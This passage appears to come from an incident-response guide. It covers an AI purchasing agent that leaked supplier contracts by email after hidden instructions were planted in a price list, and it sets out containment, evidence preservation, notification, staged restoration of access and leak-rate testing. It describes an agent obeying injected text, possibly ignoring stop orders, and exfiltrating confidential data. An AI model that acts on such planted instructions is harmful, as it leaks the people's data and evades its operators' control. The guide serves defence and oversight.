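In the earlier worked example, the team put the chance of hijacking at 86 per cent, a mistake at 10 per cent and misalignment at 4 per cent. If the team made only the repair for a hijacking, it would have a 14 per cent chance of missing the cause. Also correcting the old line about the law firm would reduce this to 4 per cent, assuming that line was the mistake. Blocking email to outsiders should come first, because it works under all three explanations.

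A sensible order is:

1. Copy the agent's permission settings, then suspend its access to email, shared folders and other tools. Leave it unrestarted and its memory intact.
2. Preserve the rest of the record, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.
3. Replace the agent's keys in case someone has stolen them.
4. Search other agents' documents, memory and logs for the suspect text.
5. Warn the supplier and anyone else at risk, and notify regulators where the law requires it.
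6. Repair the likely cause, test the agent and restore its access in stages.

Some of these steps will overlap. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting period doesn't pause while the team collects evidence, so the team should note when it became aware of the breach. It should also call the supplier on a number it already had, because an intruder may be reading the supplier's email.

The team should enforce the suspension through the mail server and folder permissions, because an agent told to stop might follow the injected text instead. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning that manipulated context can't override. The team also shouldn't ask the agent to clean its own memory, since the injected text could affect how it does so.

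A search for the exact hidden sentence will find copies of the price list but miss reworded versions of the sentence. Searching outgoing mail for the recipient's address can reveal other leaks even if the team doesn't know what the instruction said. The team also needs to know which agents to search. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) lists a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of a system's components, among the elements that support incident response. An inventory that also listed each agent's model, document stores and permissions would make the search much faster.

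The team can bring the agent back in stages by restoring, one at a time, the three kinds of access that made the leak possible, which Frontier Model Forum discusses as the "lethal trifecta". The manufacturer could first let its purchasing agent read contracts and trusted internal documents, with no outside email. Once that worked, the manufacturer could let the agent read suppliers' documents too. The agent could stay at that stage permanently, without outside email, because the buyer only needs a summary.

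An agent that needs outside email for its job could get that access back last, with a list of approved recipients and a person reviewing attachments. Reviewing only messages with attachments would keep the number low enough for someone to read them properly, but the list of approved recipients would have to limit leaks in the text of other emails.

The team should run the repaired agent with a dummy mailbox before each stage, and a few clean runs are not enough. If an incomplete repair had reduced the leak rate from 72 to 5 per cent, ten runs would all be clean about 60 per cent of the time. Ruling out a 5 per cent leak rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 clean runs, and ruling out 1 per cent takes 299.

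Those runs should include both the cleaned price list and documents with new injected sentences, since the next attacker will probably use different words. If the agent still leaks contracts after the team removes the planted text and corrects the old system prompt, the team should keep it suspended while they look for another document or note that could be causing the leaks and test a different model.
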